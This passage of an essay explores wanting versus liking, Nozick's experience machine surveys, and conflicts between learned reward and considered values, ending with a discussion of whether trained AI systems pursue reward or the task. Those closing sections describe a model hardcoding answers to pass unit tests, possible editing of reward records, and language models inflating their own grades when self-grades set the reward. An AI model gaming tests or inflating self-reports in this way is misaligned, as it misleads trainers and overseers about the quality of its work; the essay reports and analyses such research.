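The man chasing a memory pressed most for a feeling that annoyed him. Kent Berridge, one of the two researchers who ran the salt experiment, explains cases like this by arguing that the brain has separate processes for wanting something and for liking it. Summarising the distinction in *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, Sotala (2016) writes that liking corresponds to how good a food tastes, that wanting is closer to appetite or craving, and that some interventions suppress one without affecting the other.

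Berridge measures liking in rats by their faces. Rats lick their lips when they taste sugar and gape when they taste something bitter. In 1991 he and Elliot Valenstein stimulated the hypothalamus of rats at sites where the current made them eat. If the current worked by making food more pleasant, the rats should have licked their lips more. They didn't, and some of their reactions became more negative. Berridge and Terry Robinson later found the reverse in rats after destroying almost all the dopamine in the relevant parts of their brains. These rats no longer ate, and the experimenters had to feed them by tube, but they licked their lips as much as ever when sugar reached their tongues.

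A rat can't say what it feels, so its pleasure has to be inferred from its face. Still, the results undermine the most natural interpretation of the electrode studies. An animal may work for stimulation without enjoying it, so the behaviour of the rats and patients doesn't show that everyone is after pleasure. Portenoy's patient may have both wanted the stimulation and enjoyed it, since it was arousing, but her behaviour looks more like intense wanting than satisfaction.

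Sotala gives a much milder example of people acting against their preferences. In a test called "Less Is More", children see a tray with five treats and a tray with two, and get the treats from the tray they *don't* point at. Three-year-olds often point at the five and so get two, even though they understand the rule and presumably want five.

The distinction doesn't particularly help the guide reading. If a current can make someone want to press a button that leads to nothing else she cares about, her wanting has become detached from the rest of her values. But the distinction does show that the example of the drug the sister could take is ambiguous. A drug that raised her learned score might make her want things more without making her any happier, in which case a hedonist would refuse it too. People who imagine taking the drug usually imagine bliss, so a better question for them is whether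 they would give up the real thing for bliss.

### Nozick's machine

In *The Experience Machine*, Nozick (1974) asked whether people would choose a machine that could stimulate their brains so that they would think and feel they were writing a great novel or making a friend, while they floated in a tank with electrodes attached. They would pick their experiences from a large library and come out every two years to choose the next set. In a second version, from 1989, they would enter for life and forget having done so, and friendly beings from another galaxy would offer the same machine to everyone else. For the sister, the machine would combine the drug with the false reports, since she would feel wonderful and believe that her brother was well.

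Nozick expected most people to refuse the experience machine, and philosophers took this as a refutation of hedonism about well-being, the view that only pleasure and pain make a life better or worse for the person living it. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*, one survey of the literature lists 28 scholars who thought the argument succeeded. What is good for people doesn't follow logically from what they value, because most people could value something that isn't good for them. The argument's defenders say instead that the best explanation of why so many people value reality is that it is valuable.

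We can address the question of motive without that step. A person who would refuse a life that felt much better seems to want something other than good feelings, whether or not she is wise to want it.

In defense of hedonism, Silverstein (2000) argued that even the preference for reality comes from the desire for pleasure, which shapes all our other desires. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that this assumes the theory in dispute. It finds a weaker version plausible, in which the thought of plugging in is distressing and people avoid immediate distress even when enduring it would benefit them later, as when they put off going to the dentist.

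Another reply is that people don't accept the terms of the thought experiment, because they worry that the machine will break down or that artificial friends won't be convincing. For *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (2013), Dan Weijers gave Nozick's original scenario to 79 students, and 84% refused to plug in. By his count, 34% of those who refused had rejected some part of the scenario, another 10% had added frightening details, and 9% disliked the idea of coming out every two years.

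These doubts explain some of the refusals but not most. About 66 of the 79 students refused and 13 accepted. If we exclude the 22 or so who rejected part of the scenario, 77% of the rest refused. If we also exclude the other two groups, and assume that nobody belonged to more than one, about 70% refused. The 10% may be too high, because Weijers included people who found the machine unnatural, and Nozick himself objected to its artificiality.

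Some people refused for the sake of others. One of Weijers's students said, "I can't because I have responsibilities to others," and a philosopher in a later study by Löhr said that his girlfriend would be sad. Tests of theories of well-being have to set these answers aside, because they concern what is right rather than what is good for the person choosing. But they are some of the most useful answers in the data about motive, because a woman who would be happier in the machine and stays out for her brother's sake is doing what the guide reading predicts. The machine would also remove any guilt she felt, which weakens the hedonist's reply that she only wants to avoid guilt.

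### What if you are already in the machine?

People may refuse because they prefer to leave things as they are, a tendency called status quo bias. One can test this by reversing the offer. In The Chronicle of Higher Education's retelling, a man comes to your door, explains that your whole life so far has been a computer program, and asks whether you would like to be unplugged. If people simply valued reality, they should say yes.

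De Brigard (2010), in *If you like it, does it matter if it's real?*, put versions of this question to students and concluded that refusing Nozick's machine isn't evidence that people value being in touch with reality. In the most quoted result, only 13% chose reality, but the real life on offer was in a maximum-security prison, as Rowland (2017) notes in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*. When it was the life of a millionaire in Monaco, 50% chose reality. Each version had 24 students, so these percentages represent about three and twelve students.

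Even the Monaco result is hard to interpret. As Rowland points out, the reversed scenario doesn't remove status quo bias, because it makes the machine the status quo. Someone who left would also lose everyone she had ever known, so she might be staying for them, even though they are simulated.

Weijers tried to make neither the machine nor reality the status quo. In his final version, a stranger called Boris has spent half his life in a machine and half in reality, without noticing the switches, and most of his best experiences happened in the machine. Of 82 students, 54.5% thought Boris should choose the machine for the rest of his life. Weijers reached this version in steps. Removing irrelevant details from Nozick's story raised the share in favour of the machine by 16 percentage points. Asking about a stranger added 12, and giving the stranger a past in the machine added another 12. If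 only the last step reduced status quo bias, the bias accounts for less than a third of the change. If choosing for a stranger also reduced it, as Weijers intended, the bias accounts for up to 60%.

*The experience machine and the expertise defense*, by Löhr, reports that some people who reject the machine for themselves would still advise a stranger to enter it permanently. Löhr also tested whether expertise protects against such inconsistencies, and found that philosophers were only slightly more consistent than other people. Among those who chose reality, 46% of the philosophers had misread or resisted the scenario, compared with 39% of the others.

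### When the machine offers no extra pleasure

Boris's life in the machine would be far more enjoyable than his real one, so people who think reality matters could still choose the machine for him if they also think enough pleasure can outweigh reality. Rowland thinks many people hold this view, and that it explains why De Brigard's students were much keener to avoid prison than Monaco.

To test it, Rowland gave 81 people recruited online a new version in which Boris would be equally happy either way. This time, 73, or about 90%, said he should choose reality. Seven of the eight who chose the machine gave explanations suggesting they had ticked the wrong box or thought the machine would be safer or more pleasant.

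The survey had no option for "it makes no difference", which is the answer a hedonist should give. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this a serious mistake. Rowland replies that people had to explain their choice, and only one of the 73 said it made no difference. Indifferent people should also have split about evenly between the options. This seems a good answer to the objection that the missing option produced the result.

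A harder objection is that Boris gives up nothing by choosing reality. Someone who thinks there is a 1% chance that reality matters should still choose it when the pleasure is equal, just as she would take a free lottery ticket. So Rowland's result suggests that most people give reality some weight, but it doesn't show how much.

The philosopher Shelly Kagan imagined a similar case, in which a businessman dies happy, believing that his family loves him and his colleagues respect him, when they were all deceiving him for their own gain. Most people think his life went worse than that of a man with the same experiences who really was loved. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer respond to arguments of this kind that moral judgements may be influencing people's answers. For instance, people may prefer a real scientist's life to a simulated one because only the real scientist's discoveries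 benefit the world.

### How the wording changes the answer

In *Experience Machine Experiments*, Weijers (2018) surveyed 140 Americans outside universities, all with at least a high-school education. He asked whether accepting a permanent place in an experience machine would be the best thing they could do for themselves. He told them to imagine that they had tried it before, that life there was vastly more enjoyable, and that they would have none of the health problems of ordinary life. 42% said they should accept.

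He then told another 101 people that all their family and friends had already gone into machines of their own. Whatever the participants chose, they would never have contact with the real people again, but the machine would give them the experience of contact with improved versions. The share who said they should accept rose to 68%.

Weijers takes this to mean that reality isn't very good without one's family. That counts against the claim that people value reality as such, but it supports the guide reading better than he suggests. Both machines offered delightful simulated relatives, so a person who wanted only the feeling of being with her family would have had no more reason to refuse the first machine than the second. The difference of 26 percentage points suggests that some people wanted to be with their actual relatives and had less reason to stay out once that was impossible. Similarly,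 the sister may care about her actual brother without caring much about "contact with reality" in general.

Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven (2018) found that 29% of people in their study would enter an experience machine, while 53% would take a pill that gave them pleasant experiences. People may find pills more familiar than tanks, but the pill also changes how a person feels without changing what she perceives. In the sister's case, the machine is like the false reports and the pill is like the drug. Many people would apparently accept feelings that don't fit their situation if they can still see what the situation is.

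| The choice | Share choosing the machine or pill |
|---|---|
| Stay in the machine, or leave it for prison | 87% |
| Enter, when family and friends have entered their own machines | 68% |
| A stranger with half his life in the machine, where life is better | 54.5% |
| Take a pill that gives pleasant experiences | 53% |
| Stay in the machine, or leave it to be a millionaire in Monaco | 50% |
| Enter a machine with vastly more enjoyable experiences | 42% |
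| Enter a machine, in the study that also offered the pill | 29% |
| Enter Nozick's machine, original wording | 16% |
| A stranger who would be equally happy either way | 10% |

The samples differ as well as the questions, so the gaps between rows don't measure exactly what each change in wording does. Some of the order makes sense, because people are more willing to choose the machine when it offers more pleasure or when reality has less in it that they care about. But results for the three versions that simply ask about entering a machine range from 16% to 42%. *Experience Machines, Conflicting Intuitions and the Bipartite Characterization of Well-being* (Stevenson, 2018) reports that hedonists use results like these to deny that there is a widespread intuition against the machine. *Reality Doesn't Matter* (De Brigard, 2025) adds that people may refuse because they dislike risk.

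In Weijers's larger survey, people who had felt depressed in the past week, or who were interested in virtual reality, were more likely to accept. He warns that some of these links may be coincidences, because he tested many possible predictors without correcting for the number of tests. But the link with depression is plausible, since a person whose life feels terrible has less to lose by accepting.

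### Paying for something nobody will notice

When the machines are imaginary, people may say whatever makes them sound admirable, because their answers have no consequences. To put money at stake, Arrieta and Bolte (2023), in *Red or Blue Pill?*, registered a design in which participants choose on behalf of Alex, who wants two books with handwritten notes from their authors. There is also a set with fake notes, and nobody, including Alex, can tell the two sets apart. Participants decide how much Alex should lose from a surprise bonus, up to $50, to get the genuine notes. They decide once for the case where he will know which set he has and once for the case where he won't.

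If only Alex's experience matters, the genuine notes are worth nothing to him in the second case, and taking his money for them just makes him poorer. *What You Don't Know May Hurt You* (Arrieta Zefferino) also has people choose for others. In that study, 22% treated a person's welfare as depending only on beliefs, 42% treated it as independent of beliefs, and 29% cared about both. So 71% gave some weight to how things really were.

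This is better evidence than an opinion about a tank, but it concerns what people think is good for someone else. A participant could respect Alex's wish for genuine notes and still not care whether her own books were fake.

### Diet cola, detective novels and theorems

A mathematician might refuse a drug that gave her the feeling of having proved a famous theorem. The same evening, she might drink a diet cola, read a detective novel and have a glass of wine. It isn't obvious why she rejects one substitute and enjoys the others.

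Part of the answer is that the cola and the novel may not be substitutes for anything she wants. Sweetness evolved as a sign of calories, but if her learned score became attached to the sweet taste, the cola gives her what she values. A detective novel gives her a puzzle and suspense, and she never wanted a real murder. The drug is different because she wants a proof and the drug doesn't give her one.

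On Byrnes's account of credit assignment, people are born with drives such as curiosity and a liking for admiration, and they learn to want to prove theorems because doing so satisfies those drives. This suggests that the mathematician's answer should depend on what she is offered. She might happily accept help with a different but equally important problem, because she would still satisfy her curiosity and impress her colleagues. She would probably refuse a false memory of the proof, or a burst of pleasure like that from cocaine. If somebody secretly gave her the proof and let her take the credit, she might be tempted, depending on whether she cared more about understanding it or about being famous. These are guesses, but a survey of mathematicians could test them.

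This explanation can be made to fit any choice, because whatever substitute a person accepts, we can say afterwards that it had what she really valued. We need an independent way to find out what she valued, and one option is to see how she reacts to the truth. Someone who learns that her cola contained no sugar usually doesn't mind. A mathematician who finds a gap in her proof is miserable, even though finishing it felt exactly as finishing a correct proof would have. By this test, the mathematician valued having a correct proof, while the cola drinker didn't value the sugar.

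The test is less clear for art. An art collective once bought a Warhol drawing worth about $20,000, made 999 copies, mixed the original in with them and sold all 1,000 for $250 each. The buyers knew that they would probably get a copy and could never find out. Some may have wanted to take part in the prank more than they wanted to own a Warhol.

Another explanation is that people may tolerate a substitute as long as it doesn't stop them from pursuing their other values. A novel takes an evening, and the reader's work and family are still there when she closes it, whereas Nozick's later version of the machine is explicitly for life. This explanation fits Weijers's finding that more people would enter the machine once they had already lost their families. Some people suggest that the brain's existing values also act to keep themselves in use, and so resist anything that would make them permanently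 idle. That would also explain the difference between an evening and a lifetime, but the simpler explanation only has to assume that people care about those they would be leaving.

Neither explanation works well for the wine, which she may drink just for how it makes her feel. It probably matters that she has already felt what wine does but has never taken the theorem drug. The electrode cases fit this too, because all the rats and patients who pressed compulsively had already felt the current. If experience is the main difference, many people who now refuse the machine would want to stay after a trial. But experience can't be the only factor, because most people who try cocaine don't become dependent on it. Also, Weijers's respondents were only told to imagine having tried the machine, which can't change a learned score the way a real trial could.

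People may instead inherit their concern for real things from evolution, or pick it up from the people around them, rather than learn it individually. An ancestor who was content to imagine that her children were fed would have left fewer descendants. This could explain why people insist on the real thing with family but not with sweeteners, which no ancestor encountered. But no ancestor encountered an experience machine either, and many people refuse it. Evolution would have had to give them a general concern for what is real, and then it is puzzling that the concern doesn't extend to sugar.

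A more cynical explanation is that people want the feeling in every case and won't admit it when the subject is noble. In a 2025 chapter, De Brigard points to virtual worlds such as Second Life, where users find meaning in simulated experiences. This counts against the idea that people scorn anything virtual. But other people control many of the characters in Second Life, so a friendship there can be real even though the setting is simulated. A better test would be whether users mind learning that a friend was a program all along.

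### Would she want to be calm when she decides?

In Weijers's American sample, 58% stayed out of a machine that offered vastly more enjoyment, and about 90% of Rowland's sample preferred reality for Boris, though he would be equally happy in either life. If people wanted only the good feeling, everyone who accepted the terms would have entered the machine, and nobody would have cared which life Boris chose. But 53% accepted the pill, which they would not have done if their own feelings mattered to them only as a guide. The simplest interpretation is that most people want both to feel good and to have the things they care about, in proportions that vary a lot. This fits Byrnes's claim that a weak wireheading drive is common and a strong one rare.

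The surveys may underestimate how much people care about things besides their feelings. In several of them, participants were told to ignore the effects on family and friends and to say what was best for the person choosing. The sister could answer truthfully that the machine would be best for her, then refuse it because her brother needs her.

But these are surveys, and the philosopher Basil Smith objects that people answering a questionnaire don't feel what they would feel in front of a real machine. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this as an advantage, because calm people make better judgements about what is valuable. But Smith's objection is serious if we want to know what motivates people. For example, an exhausted woman at her brother's bedside might accept an offer that she would reject on a questionnaire.

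The surveys also can't rule out the hedonist view that people choose whatever makes them feel better right now. When the sister imagines entering the machine while her brother is ill, the thought is horrible, and she says no. Both the guide reading and the hedonist reading predict this answer. On the guide reading, the horror is how her evaluator registers that the plan is bad for him, while on the hedonist reading, she says no to make the horror stop.

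These two motives call for different choices if somebody offers her a sedative before she decides, one that would make her feel perfectly fine about leaving her brother. If she only wants to escape the horror, taking the sedative works as well as refusing the machine, and once she has taken it she has no reason to refuse the machine. If she cares about her brother, she should refuse the sedative too, for the same reason that Gandhi refuses the murder pill. People do take sedatives before a flight, but usually because they already believe the plane is safe.

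## When the score and considered values disagree, which should be trusted?

A person's considered values are the things she says she cares about after thinking it over, and when her learned score disagrees with them, either could be mistaken. A nervous flyer who takes a sedative trusts her belief that the plane is safe more than her fear. But a man who has always said he wants to be a lawyer may dread every morning at the firm and conclude that he was wrong about what he wanted.

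### How a means comes to feel like an end

Byrnes's habit of reaching for his phone is a small example of such a disagreement. He did it even when he wasn't thinking about Twitter, but if somebody had asked whether he cared about holding a phone, he would presumably have said no.

Learned scores have to spread to means to be useful, as the thirsty monkey's score for juice spread to the tone. But the score doesn't include the reason for it. Byrnes has vaguely imagined an AI that would record the reason as links, one from an innate drive to "Twitter" and another from "Twitter" to "reach for the phone", so that people could look up why the AI liked something. He doesn't know whether this could work.

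In a brain, further learning limits the harm a mistaken score can do. If Twitter closed down, reaching for the phone would bring less reward than the score predicted, and each shortfall would lower the score. The mistake is more serious if a designer copies such scores into a fixed reward function, because the agent then earns reward for the means itself and there is no shortfall to correct the score.

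### Stuck one step from the goal

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) use a three-state example in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* to show how badly this can turn out. An agent starts in a common state, where it gains and loses nothing. Suppose each attempt to leave has a 1% chance of succeeding, so the agent waits 100 steps on average. It then reaches an instrumental goal, where it loses 1 point per step. It can stay there or go on to the terminal goal, which gives it 100 points and sends it back to the start.

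An agent that always moves on from the instrumental goal earns 100 − 1 = 99 points every 102 steps, or about 0.97 per step. An agent that stays there gets −1 per step, the worst possible average.

Now suppose the agent's reward function mixes the true reward r with V, the value of each state, which measures how much reward tends to follow from it if the agent acts well:

r̂ = (1 − β)r + βV

Marklund and colleagues call β the degree of conflation. If we set the value of the common state to 0, the terminal goal has a value of about 99. The instrumental goal has a value of about 97, because it is only one step away from the 100 points. With a β of just 3%, the agent's reward for being at the instrumental goal is 0.97 × (−1) + 0.03 × 97, or about 1.9.

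| What the agent does | True average reward | Average reward by the mixed function |
|---|---|---|
| Goes on to the terminal goal every time | 0.97 | 1.0 |
| Stays at the instrumental goal | −1 | 1.9 |
| Never leaves the common state | 0 | 0 |

An agent that maximises the mixed function therefore stays at the instrumental goal forever. In this example, this happens for any β above about 2%. If the terminal goal gave only 20 points and the wait averaged 15 steps, the threshold would be about 13%. Marklund and colleagues prove that any degree of conflation, however small, will produce the worst result if the prize is large enough and the wait is long enough. The example is so sensitive to β because the agent can't return to the terminal goal often but can stay at the instrumental goal indefinitely.

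Designers can make this mistake without intending to reward means. Suppose an AI assistant sees Alice choose vegetables over ice cream. She may prefer the taste, or she may dislike vegetables and eat them for her health. In the second case, the assistant should look for healthier ice cream, not cook more vegetables. A common method for learning a reward function from people's choices shows them two short clips of behaviour and assumes they prefer the clip with more reward. But people also consider what is likely to happen after the clip ends. Marklund and colleagues prove that if people do this, and each comparison is between two single steps from the same situation, then with enough data the method learns V itself, so β is 100%. Longer clips produce a mixture.

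Something similar seems to have happened in a 2018 study by Borja Ibarz and colleagues, who trained agents on Atari games with learned reward functions. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player has to use a ladder on the way to a key. The learned reward was high when the agent climbed the ladder, and the agent stayed at the top indefinitely. Marklund and colleagues also imagine an AI therapist for patients who wash their hands compulsively. Human therapists ask such patients to delay washing for a minute, then for longer. An AI that earned reward for each short delay might never ask for a longer one, because a cured patient would stop coming.

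The proof that a slight mixture of means and ends is disastrous covers only the three-state example, and Marklund and colleagues expect real reward functions to mix them less neatly than their formula does. A partial remedy dates from 1999, when Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell showed how to reward progress without changing which behaviour is best. The agent gains a bonus when it moves to a more valuable state and loses the bonus when it moves back, so it gains nothing extra by staying where it is.

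In these cases, considered values are the better guide. The patient wants to be free of his compulsion, and he would be dismayed to spend the rest of his life practising for a minute at a time.

### Frankfurt's unwilling addict

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt describes a harder conflict in his 1971 essay *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*. He distinguishes first-order desires (desires to do something) from second-order desires (desires to have a certain desire). For example, a doctor who treats addicts might want to feel their craving in order to understand it, but not want to take the drug. Frankfurt uses the term "second-order volition" for wanting a particular desire to be the one that moves you to act, and the doctor has no such volition about the craving.

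Frankfurt's unwilling addict wants to take a drug and also wants to abstain. He wants the desire to abstain to win, which Frankfurt calls a second-order volition, but the craving is stronger and he takes the drug. Frankfurt thinks the addict can meaningfully say that the force moving him is not his own. A second addict, whom Frankfurt calls a wanton, has no preference about which of his desires wins. A third, the willing addict, is delighted to be addicted. According to Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi's *Frankfurt's Theory*, he would do whatever was necessary to get the craving back if he lost it.

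The unwilling addict, for example, should trust his considered values over his score. He knows exactly what the drug does, so he isn't missing any information. He might well ask a friend to hide the drug. If his strongest desire were always what he really wanted, that friend would be working against him. The strength of the craving isn't even good evidence that he enjoys the drug, because people can want something without liking it. Sripada (2017), in *Frankfurt's Unwilling and Willing Addicts*, notes that the willing and unwilling addicts both lack control over what they do, but differ in whether their actions express who they are.

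But second-order volitions can be mistaken too. Course notes from Pomona College raise the questions of whether these volitions are always what a person really wants, and why we should stop at the second order when someone could also have third-order ones. A man who enjoys hurting people but wishes he didn't has desires with the same structure as the unwilling addict's. So does a girl who loves mathematics but wishes she didn't, because she has grown up believing that it is unfeminine. Most people would side with the man's second-order volition and against the girl's, so they must be relying on something other than the order of the desires.

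Scanlon, another philosopher, mentions that a desire may instead be truly part of a person because of its role in her life or its relation to her other desires. This helps with the case of the girl, whose love of mathematics fits with her curiosity and enjoyment of puzzles. The addict's craving conflicts with most of what he cares about. But a craving can play a large role in someone's life, so a desire's relation to the person's other desires probably matters more than its role.

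Byrnes gives a further reason not to treat considered values as a separate authority. In *Valence & Normativity*, he argues that all desires, preferences and values are built out of valence, the brain's score for a thought. If so, wanting to sit down because one's legs hurt and wanting justice for the oppressed both come from the same learning process. A commenter who shares this general picture points out that a thing can seem good while the thought of oneself pursuing it seems bad. On this view, the unwilling addict's brain gives a high score to the drug and a low score to being someone who takes it.

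If so, the addict's conflict is between two learned scores. He could still have reason to trust the score for the thought of being an addict, because that thought may take in years of consequences, while the thought of the drug covers only the next hour. The girl's low score for being a mathematician may mainly reflect how other people have treated her. To decide which score to trust, we need to know what each one is based on.

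### When a feeling corrects a belief

Wentworth and his co-author David Lorell think people are often wrong about their own values. People say things like "I thought I wanted that, but I tried it and it was disappointing", which sounds like someone correcting a belief. But facts about how things are don't seem to imply anything about how they should be, so it isn't clear what evidence could correct a belief about one's values.

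Wentworth and Lorell treat reward as the evidence of what a person values. In *Values Are Real Like Harry Potter*, they describe someone who thinks he values power enough to accept some harm to others. When he gets a chance to gain power by harming somebody, he feels much more squeamish than he expected. He realises that he would have felt this way all along, so his values haven't changed, but he had been wrong about them. He is right to trust the feeling over the value he would have confidently stated.

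They don't think a person should accept every feeling at face value. Their example is a man trying escamoles, a Mexican dish, for the first time. He enjoys the taste and concludes that escamoles are good. Then he learns that they are ant larvae, feels disgusted and lowers his estimate of them. Next he hears that they are very healthy and raises it again, without any new feeling, because he already values health. Finally, he realizes that his automatic aversion to putting insects in his mouth would make him feel disgusted whatever his values were, so he partly undoes the reduction he made out of disgust.

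Lorell compares this to wet pavement, which is evidence of rain, but much weaker evidence if the sprinklers are on. Suppose the man initially thinks there is a 50% chance that escamoles are bad by his own values. If he would feel disgust 90% of the time when they were bad and 10% of the time when they weren't, feeling disgust should raise his estimate to 90%. But if he knows his aversion to insects makes those figures 95% and 90%, his estimate should rise only to about 51%.

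The aversion may still be useful, for instance because it protected his ancestors from disease. If Carruthers is right that unpleasantness represents what has tended to be bad for survival, the man's disgust could be accurate and still be poor evidence of what he cares about.

This leaves the question of what makes his beliefs about his values true or false. Aronowitz argues in *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities* that neither the expected value of a person's actions nor the intrinsic reward of outcomes gives a complete account of her values. Wentworth and Lorell compare values to a strange object in a computer-generated video. The object doesn't exist, but viewers can still notice a scratch on it and predict that the scratch will be there in the next scene, because the simplest way to describe the images is as many views of one object. Similarly, they say, a person has values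 to the extent that the simplest description of her rewards is that they come from one consistent way of valuing things.

A commenter gave the example of rats that were repelled by salt until their bodies needed it. It seems more accurate to say that the rats always valued a healthy balance of salt than that their values suddenly reversed. The reply was that the rats' values stayed the same if always valuing a healthy balance is the simpler description of all their rewards. But if two different sets of values describe someone's rewards more simply than one set does, as may happen when she has a child, her values have changed.

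### Hacked, or valued?

Wentworth and Lorell treat a drug rush as faulty evidence about a person's values. If half of a television screen suddenly turned blue, a viewer would conclude that the television had broken, not that the object in the video was now half blue. Drugs are well known to interfere with reward, so someone who feels a rush can explain it without supposing that it reflects her values.

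A critic answers that since there is no real object behind the screen, nothing makes it wrong to count the blue half as part of the object. He gives the example of singing, which feels meaningless to him when he is ill. He could say that illness distorts his rewards, or that he values singing only when he is healthy, and both descriptions fit his whole history of rewards. One person may likewise say that a drug hacks her reward system, while another with the same experiences says that the drug is awesome and he values it. The critic doesn't see how they could resolve the disagreement, even in principle.

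One of the theory's defenders compares this to estimating the temperature of a gas. In the simple statistical model of a gas, even someone who knew the speed of every particle would be slightly unsure of the temperature. People can still talk usefully about temperature. Perhaps two people with the same rewards can disagree about their values because they started with different assumptions.

The comparison with temperature understates the problem, because measuring more particles brings different estimates of the temperature closer together. Suppose one person starts out 90% sure that the drug is hacking her, and another starts out only 10% sure that it is hacking him. "It's hacking me" and "I value this" predict the rush equally well, so after a thousand more rushes they would still be 90% and 10% sure, and they could still disagree even if they agreed on everything about the brain.

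The theory works much better when the two explanations make different predictions. If the man's disgust comes only from knowing that he is eating insects, it should disappear when somebody serves him escamoles without telling him what they are. The would-be lawyer can move to another firm to find out whether he dreads the law or just his present boss.

Beliefs about values can also change the rewards that are supposed to be evidence for those beliefs. A man who decides that he isn't squeamish about insects may eat them more often and stop minding, which partly makes his belief true. Another commenter imagines someone who loses all her brain's reward signals and receives a device for programming new ones. She would probably set it using what she remembers of her values, so her values would now determine her rewards. The reply compares her to a company that restores a lost database from temporary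 copies but still normally relies on the database for the correct records. The comparison seems fair for such an extreme case, but people often try to make themselves enjoy what they already think is worthwhile. Byrnes doubts that all this learning and reflection leads towards a fixed thing called "our values". If he is right, some disagreements between a person's score and her considered values have no correct answer for her to discover.

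### Telling correction from corruption

Even so, people need some way to decide whether a change in their score has improved it. One possible test is whether the score changed through contact with the thing it evaluates. The man who eats escamoles learns how they taste, whereas the sister's drug would make her content without teaching her anything about her brother.

A better test than contact is whether the score would have changed differently if the object had been different. A reader of Byrnes describes a brother who liked mushrooms as a child until he ate some at a restaurant, got carsick on a mountain road and vomited. He has hated mushrooms ever since, but he would have come to hate chicken if he had eaten that instead, so contact isn't enough. It isn't necessary either, since someone can reasonably stop wanting a food after reading that it is poisonous.

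By this test, adopting the political opinions of a new neighbourhood is suspicious if the person would have adopted whatever opinions the neighbours held. But the test doesn't rule out wanting cocaine for its rush, because the rush depends on the cocaine. The test can show that a score is wrong about its object, but not that the object isn't worth wanting.

Another possible test is whether the person endorses the change once she knows how it came about. The boy might agree that the mushrooms were not to blame, even if they still make him feel sick. But her answer can depend on whether we ask before or after the change.

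| Change | Would it have gone differently if the object had been different? | Would the person endorse it beforehand? | Would the person endorse it afterwards? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone tries a new food and likes it | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A boy is carsick after eating mushrooms and comes to hate them | No | No | Probably not |
| A man gets to know people he despised and comes to like them | Yes | No | Yes |
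| Gandhi takes the murder pill | No | No | Yes |
| A child reaches puberty and becomes interested in romance | No | Often not | Yes |

If only the earlier answer counts, the man should never get to know the people he despises, but counting only the later answer makes the murder pill fine, along with any drug that creates a willing addict. Puberty and the murder pill get almost the same answers in the table, although hardly anyone considers puberty corruption. One commenter suggests that people learn to recognise some changes in values, such as puberty, as "legal" and others, such as heroin addiction, as "illegal", which describes the difference without explaining it.

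It may be more useful to ask the person beforehand whether the process is a good way to reach a view, without telling her where it will lead. The man could agree that meeting people is a good way to form an opinion of them, even though he would hate the opinion he will form. Gandhi wouldn't agree that swallowing a pill is a good way to decide whether killing is wrong. A child who finds romance disgusting might accept that growing up is a reasonable way to find out what adults see in it.

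The result of this test may also depend on how we describe the process, since the man might refuse if we called it letting his enemies charm him. And the test can't assess the values people acquire before they have any view about how to acquire them. A child whose friends all admire hard work may come to enjoy being dutiful, but the same child might have come to enjoy solving puzzles if their parents had set them. In either case, the child could grow up to look back and approve.

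Still, these tests are useful for many ordinary conflicts. Suppose the sister has spent months nursing her brother and has always said that she wants to be with him. One evening she imagines moving away and feels unexpected relief. If the relief disappears after she sleeps properly for a week, it was probably due to exhaustion. But if it persists, and is stronger on days when he is cruel than when he is kind, it is better evidence that she has been wrong about what she wants. She can take a week's rest and still come back to him, so she has good reason to try it before deciding whether to leave.

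## Do trained AI systems pursue the score or the task?

The sister could learn something from a week's rest because it would remove one possible cause of her relief and leave everything else in her life unchanged. Researchers can test a trained AI system in a similar way, and more thoroughly, because they can copy it, change one thing in each copy and compare the results. They need such tests because a system that pursues a high score behaves the same as one that pursues the task whenever doing the task is the best way to get the score.

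Suppose a language model has to write a function that sorts lists. Its trainers run five unit tests, which are short programs that compare the function's output with the right answer, and reward the model if all five pass. The model writes a function that recognises the five test lists and returns stored answers. This is specification gaming, because the model earns the reward in a way the trainers didn't intend. The model may have been aiming at the reward signal itself, which is called reward optimisation. In that case, it would just as readily skip the function and edit the trainers' record of the reward. But it may instead have understood its task as making the tests pass, or have a habit of storing answers because that worked before.

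Turner points out that an influential 2016 paper used the term "reward hacking" for both specification gaming and pursuing reward itself. When language models cheated a lot in 2025, people asked him whether this refuted his argument that training doesn't generally make a system want reward. He answers that almost all of the cheating was specification gaming, which his argument didn't address.

A model's written reasoning doesn't settle whether it pursues the score or the task. Turner lists four possible explanations for a model writing that it should do something "to get higher reward". The model may be using "reward" loosely to mean doing well, imitating texts in which AIs talk about reward, seeking reward as a means to something else, or valuing reward for its own sake. Turner argued against only the last.

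A model can also think about its grader, the process that scores its output, without writing anything about it. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) cites evidence from two of Anthropic's models. In about 5% of sampled training episodes, a monitor that reads internal activity found signs that Claude Opus 4.8 was aware of a grader, even though neither the prompt nor the model mentioned grading. When researchers suppressed the representation of the grader inside Claude Fable 5, its behaviour changed and it earned less reward. The representation therefore affected what the model did, but this doesn't show that the model was pursuing the score, since a model pursuing the task could also think about its grader.

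### Models that mark their own work

*Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (November 2025) describes an experiment in which some models could set their own reward. The experiment used two fairly small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, and three tasks: deciding whether a film review was positive, doing single-digit arithmetic, and summarising a news article in one sentence. Each training run lasted 500 rounds.

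In the control condition, the model gave an answer and an external check set the reward. In the "honest" condition, the model also graded its own answer between 0 and 1, but the grade had no effect on the reward. In the "selfgrade" condition, the grade was the reward. The last two conditions used the same prompts, so any difference between them should come from whether the grade set the reward.

On the summaries, Llama's reward in the selfgrade condition rose to about 0.95 while its accuracy stayed at about 0.05. In the control condition, both were about 0.20. The average grade exceeded the average accuracy by about 0.92 in the selfgrade condition and 0.55 in the honest condition, so about 60% of the inflation occurred even when inflating grades earned no reward. On film reviews, the gap was about 0.20 when grades set the reward, and around zero or below when they didn't. Mistral inflated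 its grades but still got about 75% of the arithmetic right.

For summaries, "accuracy" is a ROUGE score, which measures how much wording a summary shares with a reference summary. A good summary in different words can score low, so some of the apparent overconfidence in the honest condition may come from the measure.

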